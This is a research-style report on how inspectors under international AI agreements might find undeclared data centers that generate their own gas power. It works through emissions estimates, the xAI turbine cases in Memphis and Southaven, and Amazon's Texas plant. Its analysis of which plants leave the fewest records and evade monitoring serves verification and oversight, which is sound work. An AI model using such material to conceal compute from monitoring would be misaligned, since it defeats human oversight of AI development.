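# Detecting hidden AI data centers that generate their own power

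## How a data center makes its own power, and what that leaves to see

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and their power supply and cooling. The largest ones train and run AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and each can draw hundreds of megawatts, about what a city uses. Most buy their electricity from a utility, but since 2024 a growing number of developers, most of them in the United States, have built their own power plants beside the computer halls. This is called self-generation, and developers do it to get power sooner. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 survey by the market-intelligence firm Cleanview, Thomas puts the wait for a grid connection in Virginia's main data center district at up to seven years. A truck-mounted gas turbine can be running a few weeks after it arrives.

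Self-generation also affects the search for hidden AI data centers. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI development, which would require countries or companies to report their large data centers. Someone would then have to look for undeclared sites, which are those the agreement covers but the owner hides. Electricity use was an obvious sign to look for.

### Electricity as a sign of training

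Every operation a chip performs uses energy, and a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore include energy monitoring among ten ways to detect violations. They argue that an investigator who knew how much energy reached a building could roughly estimate how many operations its chips had completed, and so judge whether the site was bigger than the rules allowed. They cite a precedent from economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

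A site's power supply gives a rough estimate of its computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, allow about 10 MW for 10,000 "H100-equivalents", a common measure based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. At that rate, a 100 MW site would hold about 100,000 of them. One H100 performs at best roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips reach 40 percent of that in practice, the site would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Wasil and colleagues give 10²⁵ operations as the scale of the largest training runs of 2024. The estimate is rough because newer chips do more work per watt and an outsider cannot know how heavily the owner is using them. Wasil and colleagues expected such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

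Power monitoring also requires access to the measurements. A utility has them because it reads the meter, bills the customer and studies the local network before connecting a large customer. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore list the utility's cooperation as a condition for power monitoring. For countries that will not cooperate, Wasil and colleagues consider espionage against grid operators or sensors on the grid itself. None of this works on a site that takes no power from the grid. Wasil and colleagues name placing a data center inside a power plant as a way around energy monitoring, and Koopmanschap and Barten say more broadly that off-grid power makes concealment relatively straightforward.

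They are plainly right about the utility's records. It is much less clear that the claim holds for the site as a whole, since the owner has replaced a cable with a power station, which leaves its own traces. The answer affects how an agreement should be designed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chose to rely mainly on tracking chips through their supply chain, partly because they thought covert data centers might be difficult to detect. That choice looks better if self-generation makes detection harder still, but searching for buildings deserves more of the effort if self-generation makes large sites more conspicuous.

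### Behind the meter and off the grid

Generators are behind the meter when they are on the customer's side of the utility meter, which sits where the customer's wires join the public grid. A site with such generators may still draw power from the grid, while an off-grid site has no working grid connection. People in the industry use the two terms interchangeably, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). The difference matters a lot to anyone searching for hidden data centers, because a connected site still appears in the utility's records.

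How much those files reveal depends on the connection. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with its own 1,200 MW plant and the right to import 250 MW. At full load, the utility supplies at most a quarter of the power, so its meter records far less than the site uses, but the utility still has a large customer on record at a known address. In what they call an export-only arrangement, the plant powers the computers and sends its surplus to the grid, and the data center imports nothing. From the grid side, the site would look like a power station that delivers less than its size suggests. A connected site can also open its breaker and run alone for a time, which engineers call islanding. The meter then reads zero, but the site still has its wires to the grid and its utility account.

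Many sites move from one arrangement to another. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Vantage Data Centers has run a Virginia site entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, after the local utility said it could not connect the site for many years, and that the company plans to join the grid eventually. The utility knows about the site because Vantage asked for power. A utility would have no information about such a site only if the owner never asked.

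### The machines

S&P Global reports that more than 80 percent of the on-site generation that developers have announced would run on natural gas. Four kinds of machine turn gas into electricity at these sites, and they differ in size, number and exhaust.

A simple-cycle gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine that spins a generator. The exhaust, still very hot, goes straight up a stack. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) divides the smaller models into aeroderivatives, which are essentially jet engines fixed to the ground, and industrial turbines, which are designed for stationary use. Aeroderivatives usually come in packages of 30 to 60 MW and reach full output from cold in five to ten minutes. Industrial turbines run from about 5 to 50 MW and take around twenty minutes. The 16 MW industrial model that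 xAI rented for its first large site travels on ordinary long-haul trucks.

Reciprocating engines use pistons, like car engines, but are far larger; an 11 MW unit can be more than 14 meters long. Fast-turning models produce 3 to 5 MW each and slower ones 7 to 20 MW, so a big site needs rows of them. The engines also need workers to service them. Pandey and colleagues assume a minor service every 2,000 running hours, or about a hundred services a year for a 100 MW site with 4.5 MW engines.

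In a combined-cycle plant, the gas turbine's exhaust heat makes steam, which drives a second turbine. The best large plants turn more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, and utilities prefer this design for burning gas. Pandey and colleagues estimate that construction and commissioning take about two years, on top of a multi-year wait for the turbines. Few of the planned behind-the-meter plants will use the design, so a searcher should expect less efficient machines, which burn more gas and release more waste heat for the same output.

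Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction across a ceramic layer, without a flame. They give off carbon dioxide, but hardly any of the nitrogen oxides that combustion produces. The main supplier to data centers is the American company Bloom Energy.

### A 100 MW reference site

Whether a satellite, a pipeline record or a permit search would reveal a plant depends on how much fuel it burns and how much it emits. As a worked example, the reference site generates 100 MW of electricity around the clock from natural gas in simple-cycle turbines. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, it could power about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the range in which they cannot rule out a hidden facility. The constants below are assumed, rounded values conventional in engineering and do not describe any particular plant.

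Engineers express a generator's efficiency as its heat rate, the fuel energy it burns for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, usually in British thermal units (Btu). A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so the reference site's heat rate of 10,000 means it is 34 percent efficient. To produce 100,000 kW, it burns 1,000 million Btu of gas an hour. At about 1,036 Btu per cubic foot, that is about 965,000 cubic feet an hour, or 23 million a day.

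Burning the gas turns its carbon into carbon dioxide, about 53 kg for each million Btu. At 1,000 million Btu an hour, that comes to about 53 tonnes an hour.

Burning a thousand million Btu of fuel an hour releases 293 MW. Of this, 100 MW becomes electricity and the other 193 MW leaves as heat at the generators, most of it up the stacks. The chips and the equipment around them turn the electricity into heat too, which the cooling system removes, so all 293 MW ends up outdoors. About a tenth of the fuel energy leaves as latent heat in water vapor, however, so only about 165 MW of the 193 MW warms air and metal at the generators.

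Estimating nitrogen oxides (NOx) takes one more step, because manufacturers and regulators state them as a concentration in the exhaust. Burning a million Btu of gas with just enough air produces about 8,700 cubic feet of dry exhaust. Turbines use much more air than that, and the concentration is conventionally stated as if the exhaust held 15 percent oxygen, which raises the volume to about 31,000 cubic feet. At 25 parts per million (ppm), that volume contains 0.77 cubic feet of NOx, which weighs about 42 grams when counted as nitrogen dioxide. Burning a thousand million Btu an hour therefore emits 42 kg of NOx an hour at 25 ppm, 15 kg at 9 ppm, and a little over 3 kg at 2 ppm. Roughly, a turbine with ordinary low-NOx burners achieves 25 ppm, 9 ppm takes a better burner, and 2 ppm takes a catalyst in the exhaust.

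| Reference site, 100 MW | Assumption | Rate | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel energy | 10,000 Btu per kWh | 1,000 million Btu an hour | 8.8 trillion Btu |
| Gas volume | 1,036 Btu per cubic foot | 23 million cubic feet a day | 8.5 billion cubic feet |
| Carbon dioxide | 53 kg per million Btu | 53 tonnes an hour | 465,000 tonnes |
| Heat at the generators | fuel energy minus electricity | about 190 MW | continuous |
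| Heat at the chips and their equipment | all electricity becomes heat | 100 MW | continuous |
| NOx, ordinary low-NOx burners | 25 ppm | 42 kg an hour | 366 tonnes |
| NOx, better burners | 9 ppm | 15 kg an hour | 132 tonnes |
| NOx, catalyst | 2 ppm | 3 kg an hour | 29 tonnes |
| Turbines needed, without spares | 34 MW or 16 MW units | 3 or 7 machines | |
| Piston engines for the same output | 4.5 MW units | 23 machines | |

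The figures scale with output, so a 10 MW site has a tenth of each. Better pollution controls cut NOx by a factor of twelve but barely change gas consumption or carbon dioxide. A more efficient plant lowers both, but even a combined-cycle plant at 60 percent efficiency would still need over half the fuel. An observer looking for NOx is therefore relying much more on the owner's choice of equipment than one looking for fuel use or carbon dioxide.

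Pollution controls also affect which permits a plant needs. Under United States rules, Holbrook and colleagues explain, this depends on how much the plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. A simple-cycle plant that would emit more than 250 US tons of any pollutant goes through a full federal-style review with air modeling and public comment, and one above 100 tons needs a further operating permit. Based on NOx alone, the 100 MW reference site could face the full review at 25 ppm, when it would emit about 400 tons a year. At 9 ppm it would emit about 145 tons and could need only the operating permit in addition to a state permit. At 2 ppm it would emit about 32 tons, below both federal thresholds. The cleanest version would therefore be the hardest to see from the air and produce the fewest public records.

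The Vantage site in Virginia shows that the example is realistic. It has eight industrial turbines totaling 132 MW, and neighbors a few hundred feet away say the turbines sound like jet engines.

### Finding, attributing, and showing that a site is undeclared

An observer who detects 42 kg of NOx an hour, or a row of hot stacks, has found a power plant. That is useful if nobody knew of the plant, but it doesn't show that the plant powers a hidden AI data center, and lawful plants of the same kind are multiplying. By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 behind-the-meter gas plants at US data centers, with over 115 GW of capacity; Cleanview counts 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). Thomas had found only about 2 GW operating in June. The 4.9 GW in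 operation equals 49 reference sites. Worldwide, BloombergNEF has tracked 181 GW of proposed gas-fired capacity alongside data centers, 165 GW of it in the United States, though this is not a forecast of what companies will build, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*. A hidden site in Texas or Ohio would be among many similar lawful ones, but it would stand out more in a country where no other data centers generate their own power this way.

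Attribution means showing that the plant feeds AI computing. Factories that run continuously also need steady power, and so do cryptocurrency mines, which fill halls with computers that need cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined 10,275 MW, the largest up to 500 MW. Even for lawful projects, analysts may have to piece together clues to connect a plant with the technology company behind it, as AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes.

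An inspector who can measure a data center's power draw can identify the work it is doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter outside the chips detected training hidden among declared inference, the running of finished models for users. Training repeats the same cycle of computation, which creates a regular pattern in the power draw. Many attempts to disguise the training failed, and detection weakened only when the operator varied the real work in each cycle. But the method doesn't help find a site, because the inspector first has to attach a meter to the supply, which requires knowing where the site is and having either the owner's consent or a covert way in.

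Showing that a data center is undeclared requires a rule that owners must declare their sites, a list of what they have declared, and a failed attempt to match the site to that list. No image or gas reading can supply these. A site can be obscure without being concealed. Cleanview describes one of the largest behind-the-meter projects in the country as having started up with almost no media attention, but the project is in a commercial database with its permit attached. A site can also break a different rule without being undeclared, as when xAI ran some of its Memphis turbines without permits at a publicly known campus. No covert AI data center is publicly documented, so there is no confirmed case to learn from. The known sites can test how well outsiders find a power plant and work out what it is for, but their owners were mostly not trying to hide.

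## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: how unpermitted turbines came to light

xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded, makes the chatbot Grok and trains it in data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and some later reports call it SpaceXAI. The company has twice run large groups of gas turbines there without air permits, first in Memphis and then across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Both times outsiders had to work out how many turbines there were and how many were running. At Southaven, lawyers also obtained the emails that xAI's consultant had sent to the regulator, which makes it possible to check the counts from the air against the company's own.

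### Memphis: 15 turbines in the application, 35 on the site

xAI announced in June 2024 that it was building the world's largest AI supercomputer in southwest Memphis. The site, now called Colossus 1, began operating that month, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, and even city officials did not know how xAI would power it. The Center is a nonprofit law firm that represents opponents of the turbines, so its statements about the law are one side's argument. Its photographs are easier to check.

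Members of the public found out about the turbines within a few months, but learning how many there were took longer, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from the civil rights organization's lawyers setting out their case against xAI. In January 2025, xAI's consultant prepared a permit application for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs from March 2025, obtained with help from SouthWings, a nonprofit that flies for conservation groups, showed 35, nearly twice as many as opponents had known about. The Southern Environmental Law Center put their combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a gas-fired power station that the region's federal utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, runs in nearby Brownsville.

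The application may have covered only 15 turbines because of a legal threshold. A plant that could emit 10 tons a year of any one hazardous pollutant counts as a major source and faces stricter rules. The application put formaldehyde from the 15 turbines at 9.5 tons a year, so a sixteenth emitting at the same rate would have taken the site over the limit. An application lists the machines that an owner wants to license, which in this case were fewer than half of those on the site.

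The photographs did not show whether the other 20 turbines were running. About a month later the Center released thermal images, which distinguish working turbines from idle ones by their hot exhaust. The images showed that xAI had been operating more than 30 turbines, according to *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. At least half of the turbines in use were therefore missing from the application.

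County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, although US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy required one. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. By the end of that summer the site was running on permitted turbines and power from the Tennessee Valley Authority. Counting from June 2024, the public took a few months to learn that the site had turbines, about nine months to learn how many, and about ten to see proof that most of them were running. The true delays may be shorter, since the turbines may have started later than the data center.

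### Southaven: from three turbines to 69

xAI bought the property for its second data center, Colossus 2, in March 2025. It is in Memphis, close to the state line. The company did not say how it would power the site. The local utility said in May that it had discussed supplying up to 1.1 GW but had received no final request. In July an xAI manager said the company would be "copying and pasting" its first project. The same month a company called MZX Tech bought land at 2875 Stanton Road South in Southaven, about a mile from the data center. MZX Tech is a subsidiary of xAI, registered in Wyoming with its main office in Texas. The power plant was thus in a different state from the computers, under a different regulator and a different company name.

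On July 25, 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it would bring in portable gas turbines while it sought a permit for a permanent plant. It did not specify the turbines' number, model or output. Four days later, the department agreed that the turbines needed no permit, provided that each stayed on its flatbed trailer and left within 12 months. The department also "implored" xAI to keep emissions down because the county already had poor air quality.

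The lawyers pieced together the next few months from emails they obtained through public records requests. The first three turbines arrived on August 1, and the NAACP says xAI promptly began running turbines there. On August 18 the consultant still counted three, with plans for 16. The plan grew to 17 on September 6 and 18 on September 10. By early November the consultant described all the main models as operating. In December it announced nine more, which would bring the total to 27 by December 18, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says all 18 of the first group were on site by the end of August. That looks too early, since the September emails still describe some of them as planned.

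SouthWings photographed the Southaven plant on October 31, 2025, with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The ordinary photographs showed 18 turbines, and the thermal images showed at least nine of them running. The lawyers could also tell two models apart by their exhaust stacks, which are round on the SMT-130 and rectangular on the larger TM2500.

Pollution controls are also visible from above. A catalyst for NOx needs a large boxy duct and a stack, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), and on the SMT-130s these stand about three stories high. The plaintiffs say that the newest SMT-130s still lacked finished catalysts on January 8, 2026, and that the larger turbines had none. Seeing whether a plant has these controls helps in estimating its NOx emissions, which depend heavily on them.

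The aerial counts were consistent with the emails. The consultant gave a total of 18 turbines in the fall, and the aerial count on October 31 was also 18. The consultant promised 27 by December 18, and an aerial image from January 3 showed at least 27. The thermal images gave a lower figure. They showed nine turbines running on October 31, although the NAACP, citing a November 5 email, says all 18 were powering the data center by November. A thermal image records only the machines that are hot at that moment, so it gives a minimum count of the turbines in use.

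Converting a turbine count into megawatts adds further error. The consultant first gave the output of the 18 turbines as 400.5 MW, then later supplied figures totaling 354 MW. Part of the drop came from lowering its rating for an SMT-130 from 16.5 to 13 MW. The difference of about 46 MW would power about 46,000 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio.

Even so, an estimate this rough is useful for checking an owner's claims. On January 17, 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. The turbines at Southaven could have supplied about half a gigawatt. Either the site had other power or the announcement was premature, and the turbine count isn't enough to tell which.

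Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven in late January 2026 and found 15 unpermitted turbines running. State records it obtained showed that 18 had been in use since at least November. The plant was already known, because Mississippi's regulator had explained its position on the turbines to a local newsroom, Mississippi Today, in 2025, as DeSoto County News notes. The footage was valuable because it showed that xAI was still running the turbines less than two weeks after the EPA had restated that such machines need permits.

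xAI kept adding turbines while the NAACP's lawyers prepared their case. The NAACP sued over 27 turbines on April 14, 2026, but a satellite image from the same day showed 33. By mid-June xAI had 59, according to *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal organizations representing the NAACP. At the end of July, the company agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines (Nguyen 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said full removal would take a year (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

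| Date | Observer | Method | Result | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colossus 1** | | | | **from June 2024** |
| Later in 2024 | Members of the public | not stated | Turbines without permits | a few months |
| January 2025 | xAI's consultant | Permit application | 15 turbines | 7 months |
| March 2025 | SouthWings | Aerial photographs | 35 turbines | 9 months |
| April 2025 | Southern Environmental Law Center | Thermal images | More than 30 running | 10 months |
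| **Southaven** | | | | **from August 1, 2025** |
| July 25, 2025 | State regulator | Email from xAI | Turbines on the way, number not given | a week before |
| October 31, 2025 | SouthWings | Aerial and thermal images | 18 turbines, at least 9 running | 3 months |
| January 3, 2026 | NAACP's lawyers | Aerial image | At least 27 turbines | 5 months |
| Late January 2026 | Floodlight | Thermal drone | 15 running | 6 months |
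| April 14, 2026 | NAACP's lawyers | Satellite image | 33 turbines | 8 months |
| Mid-June 2026 | Earthjustice | not stated | 59 turbines | 10 months |
| End of July 2026 | xAI and the regulator | Removal agreement | 69 turbines | 12 months |

### The dispute over "mobile" and "temporary" turbines

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, regulates stationary sources of pollution, such as power stations, separately from mobile sources, such as cars, trains and construction equipment. The owner of a stationary source needs a permit before starting to build it. xAI's turbines sat on trailers, and Mississippi's permit rules exempt mobile sources but don't define them.

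Mississippi's regulator relied on the turbines being on trailers and on the 12-month limit. It told Mississippi Today in 2025 that the federal requirements for mobile turbines did not apply to temporary ones. When the EPA issued a final rule on turbine emissions on January 15, 2026, it noted that it had historically regulated turbines, including portable ones, as stationary sources. It warned that any exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all." The state regulator responded to Floodlight that the turbines were portable or mobile units under state law and that the EPA's rule had not changed that.

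The NAACP's argument against the exemption starts from the federal definition of a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. A turbine on a parked trailer does not drive itself or carry anything, so it could only be a nonroad engine. But that category excludes any engine covered by the EPA's standards for new stationary sources, which apply to gas turbines that burn more than 10 million Btu an hour. A 13 MW turbine burns about 130 million at the reference site's heat rate. The standards also treat a turbine as stationary if it is not meant to move while it operates, even if it is mounted on a vehicle.

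Mississippi's list of exemptions does not include temporary facilities, and the state's rules provide permits for facilities that stay at a site only temporarily. The plaintiffs also doubted that the plant was temporary in any ordinary sense. An SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI had set its turbines on concrete pads, connected them to gas, water and power lines, and installed 17 transformers.

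xAI asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2026. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that the state had already treated the turbines as exempt mobile sources, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing In Fight To Keep Gas*. It also argued that only the executive branch may enforce the law, which would make private suits under the Clean Air Act unconstitutional. The state's letter gave xAI a reasonable claim to have acted in good faith. But the plaintiffs pointed to earlier cases that went ahead even though a state agency had decided that no permit was needed.

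The US Justice Department made a more unusual request in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the case as a plaintiff and then to end it. It argued that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). In July the department added that the EPA's administrator supported its motion, Kanu and Wittenberg report in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026). The lawsuit rested partly on his own agency's January rule.

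The government's filings also linked the turbines to military use of the computers, which images of the plant could not have shown. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, told the court that the US military relied on a version of Grok and had used it in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

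On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion, letting it join the case but refusing to dismiss the suit. She reasoned that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, Mississippi Today reported. She did not consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit Against Data*. The Vanguard USA describes her 28-page opinion of October 30, in which she rejected all three of xAI's arguments and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules.

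That ruling interprets the law and came before any trial. At this stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they could win on them. Brown has not found that xAI must pay a penalty, and when she issued the opinion she had not yet ruled on the request to stop the turbines. The number of turbines, their capacity and their emissions are still allegations, as The Vanguard USA points out. The number of turbines is less uncertain than the emissions figure, because images and the company's own emails support it, while the emissions figure is a calculation by the plaintiffs' expert.

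The plaintiffs estimate that the 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of NOx a year. About 313 MW of the capacity had no catalyst, and the consultant gave the NOx concentration for most of it as 25 ppm. The other 182 MW had catalysts, for which xAI's permit application assumed 2 ppm. Scaling up the reference site on those assumptions gives about 1,300 tons, three-quarters of the plaintiffs' figure. Less efficient turbines could explain the difference. Both estimates are for every turbine running at full power all year, so actual emissions were probably lower.

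The rulings have not closed the plant. Mississippi's regulator said it was not a party to the case and the order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. By October the regulator had given some of the temporary turbines another five months because the permanent ones were late. The plaintiffs had warned of this kind of extension. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), expects both rulings to lead to appeals.

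The state issued a separate permit for the permanent plant in March 2026, covering 41 turbines. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10. The plaintiffs say the permanent plant would emit almost 425 tons of NOx a year. That is about a quarter of their figure for the 27 temporary turbines, even though xAI's 2025 plans gave the permanent plant more than twice the capacity.

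### How much would carry over to a hidden site

Every observer in this case, including SouthWings and Floodlight, knew where the plants were beforehand. xAI had announced Colossus 1, and the local press had reported the purchase of the land for Colossus 2. The second building also had "MACROHARD" painted on its roof. The case is good evidence that outsiders who know a plant's location can count its turbines and show that some are running, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could find such a plant by searching a whole region.

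At Southaven, the regulator knew about the turbines a week before the first one arrived, but neither it nor xAI announced them, according to the NAACP. Detection was therefore not the main cause of the delay there either. An inspector with the regulator's cooperation could have learned about the turbines without using aircraft. If a government were helping to hide a site, however, inspectors would be in much the same position as the residents, but without a public records law to help them.

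Residents noticed the plant. One woman told Floodlight that she knew nothing of xAI's arrival until black fences went up across the street from her house. A nurse who lives less than a mile away wears earplugs at night because of the noise, according to the NAACP. The fences and the surrounding land hid most of the 114-acre site from the street, but not from the air. xAI told the neighbors very little, but it did not conceal the project as the owner of an undeclared data center would. It wrote to the regulator, applied for a permit and advertised its computers. An owner who did none of these things and built far from any houses would leave searchers with much less to start from.

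Anyone relying on occasional satellite images would struggle to keep up with construction this fast. Between April 14 and the end of July 2026, the count rose by 36 turbines, or about one every three days. An April image would have shown less than half of the turbines there in July. Turbines on trailers can also be taken away quickly, but the concrete pads, transformers and gas lines take longer to remove, so a searcher might still find where the turbines had stood.

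A searcher relying on permit records alone would also have been misled. Mississippi issued no air permit for the Southaven plant until March 11, 2026, seven months after the first turbines arrived, and that permit covered a different set of machines. The regulator was in regular contact with the company, but learned only at a meeting in July 2026 that MZX Tech had already started building on about 30 acres elsewhere in Southaven without the required water permits, as La Nación reports. Inspectors who visited the next day judged that work on one of the two properties had begun around the start of the year. The possible fines first became public that October, when the company disclosed them in a filing to its investors.

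## Amazon's Texas gas plant: tracing a power plant through permits and filings

Permit records lagged months behind the turbines at Southaven, but in West Texas they came first. In August 2026, Cleanview used the records to identify Amazon as the company behind what could become the largest gas-fired power plant in the United States. The plant is part of GW Ranch, a Pecos County project permitted for 35 turbines and up to 7.65 GW. Amazon plans to use it to power an AI data center that will initially have no grid connection.

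### From an air permit to Amazon

In August 2025 the developer, Pacifico Energy, publicly announced a 5 GW off-grid power project on more than 8,000 acres to serve large data centers, but it did not name a customer. The same month, Pacifico GW LLC applied to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) for an air permit.

TCEQ's one-page *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial* lists the permit numbers (181033, PSDTX1672 and GHGPSDTX255) and places the plant on Highway 18, about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton. According to the summary, the plant will supply an on-site data center campus and will not connect to the local grid. The applicant had therefore disclosed the plant's link to a data center, the hardest part of attribution, a year before outsiders knew whose computers the plant would power.

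The regulator, TCEQ, then issued a Spanish-language public notice, *Aviso de Solicitud y Decisión Preliminar*, dated December 4, 2025. TCEQ gave August 4 as the filing date, put the file in the Fort Stockton public library and invited comments for 30 days. The notice also links to a map marker set to a thousandth of a degree, or about 100 meters, although TCEQ warns that the marker gives only the general location. Pacifico Energy (2026) announced on January 26 that it had the permit.

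Amazon's name appeared on August 4, 2026, in a set of Texas accessibility registrations. Owners of new buildings have to register their projects so the state can check the plans for access by disabled people. Cleanview and AFP incorrectly call these registrations construction permits. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for "Building A" lists Amazon Data Services as the owner of a $300 million data center at 6000 TX-18, Fort Stockton. It does not mention Pacifico or a power plant. A second registration, for "Building B", has the same address, cost and floor area, and Cleanview counted three registrations in all.

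Both sets of documents mentioned the same highway. This suggested that they described the same project but didn't prove it, since Microsoft and Chevron were planning another off-grid campus only 30 miles to the west. According to *Scoop*, the article that broke the story, Cleanview's analysts checked satellite images and found that crews had begun clearing land at the site described in the air permit records. They then asked Amazon, which confirmed within the week that it had acquired the site and would buy the plant's power.

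Without Amazon's reply, Cleanview would have had a strong inference but no proof. The cleared land showed that someone was building at the permitted site, and the registrations showed that Amazon was building somewhere along the same road. A company hiding a data center would be unlikely to register it under its own name or to answer truthfully when asked about it. The air permit application also gave earlier notice than the registration for Building A. The application came a year before the land was cleared, while the registration is dated three days after the construction start date it lists.

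### What an application contains

A regulator must know what machines are in a plant to set limits for it. One TCEQ permit authorizes eight General Electric 6B simple-cycle turbines with a combined capacity of 352 MW and sets pollution limits for each turbine in parts per million. For a large plant, the applicant must also model how the exhaust spreads, which requires the position and height of every stack and the temperature and speed of the gas leaving it. Black's *Backup Documents Filed for Consideration of Hearing Requests* lists the contents of the file on another Texas gas plant, including the draft permit, a table of maximum emission rates, the technical review, an audit of the air modeling and the applicant's compliance history.

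A searcher can use these numbers to estimate the plant's gas use, which the applicant doesn't state. GW Ranch is permitted to emit 33.2 million US tons of greenhouse gases a year. At the reference site's 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu, that means burning about 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Gabriel Collins of Rice University estimated 1 to 2 billion cubic feet a day from the plant's capacity, according to Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the ‘Largest Power Project’*.

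The permitted emissions also help explain why the plant has two published capacities. Pacifico's 7.65 GW is the combined maximum rating of all 35 turbines, but the permit also describes a delivered output of 5 GW. The permitted emissions imply a heat rate of about 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour at 7.65 GW, which is plausible for large modern turbines, but about 13,000 at 5 GW, which would be very wasteful. The limit therefore appears to be based on nearly every turbine running at full power all year. Cleanview cautions that companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow, so the delivered output is a better starting point for estimating the number of chips.

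The permitted NOx, 2,830 tons a year, works out to a little under 3 ppm, which is consistent with the catalysts proposed in the application. The application also lists 1,925 tons of ammonia, which these catalysts use and some of which passes through them. Anyone looking for the plant's NOx from orbit can therefore expect roughly a ninth as much per unit of fuel as from a turbine at 25 ppm.

This file was especially valuable because Texas has few others like it. Hester (2026) points out in *The Great Power Secession*, an article on Texas air permits, that off-grid plants never join the queue of projects asking to connect to the state's grid, where analysts would normally spot a new power station. Texas also has no state law on where power plants may go and no general environmental review, so in practice the air permit is the main state approval such a plant needs. Pacifico avoided the grid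 operator's records by staying off the grid, but the air regulator's file describes the machines in more detail than a utility's account would have.

### How potential to emit decides the procedure

A plant's potential to emit is the most pollution it could release in a year at full power, and it determines which permits the plant needs. Conditions that a regulator can enforce, such as a cap on running hours or a required catalyst, lower it. A cap on hours is little use to a data center that runs day and night, so the potential to emit of its power plant depends mostly on the plant's size and pollution controls.

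The reference site's NOx emissions would exceed both federal thresholds at 25 ppm but neither at 2 ppm. The thresholds are 100 US tons a year for an operating permit and 250 for the full review. The same calculation gives the size at which a simple-cycle plant would reach each threshold on NOx alone.

| NOx in the exhaust | Reference site, US tons a year | Size at 100 tons | Size at 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
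| 25 ppm | 400 | 25 MW | 60 MW |
| 9 ppm | 145 | 70 MW | 170 MW |
| 2 ppm | 32 | 310 MW | 780 MW |

The last row understates the scrutiny that the cleanest plants face, because the thresholds apply to each pollutant separately. GW Ranch is permitted to emit twice as much carbon monoxide as NOx, so a plant with the same emission rates would reach 250 tons of carbon monoxide at about 320 MW, well before it reached 250 tons of NOx. Thresholds are also lower in areas where the air already violates federal standards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide cannot trigger the full review on their own. A 100 MW site with GW Ranch's controls would still stay below both thresholds.

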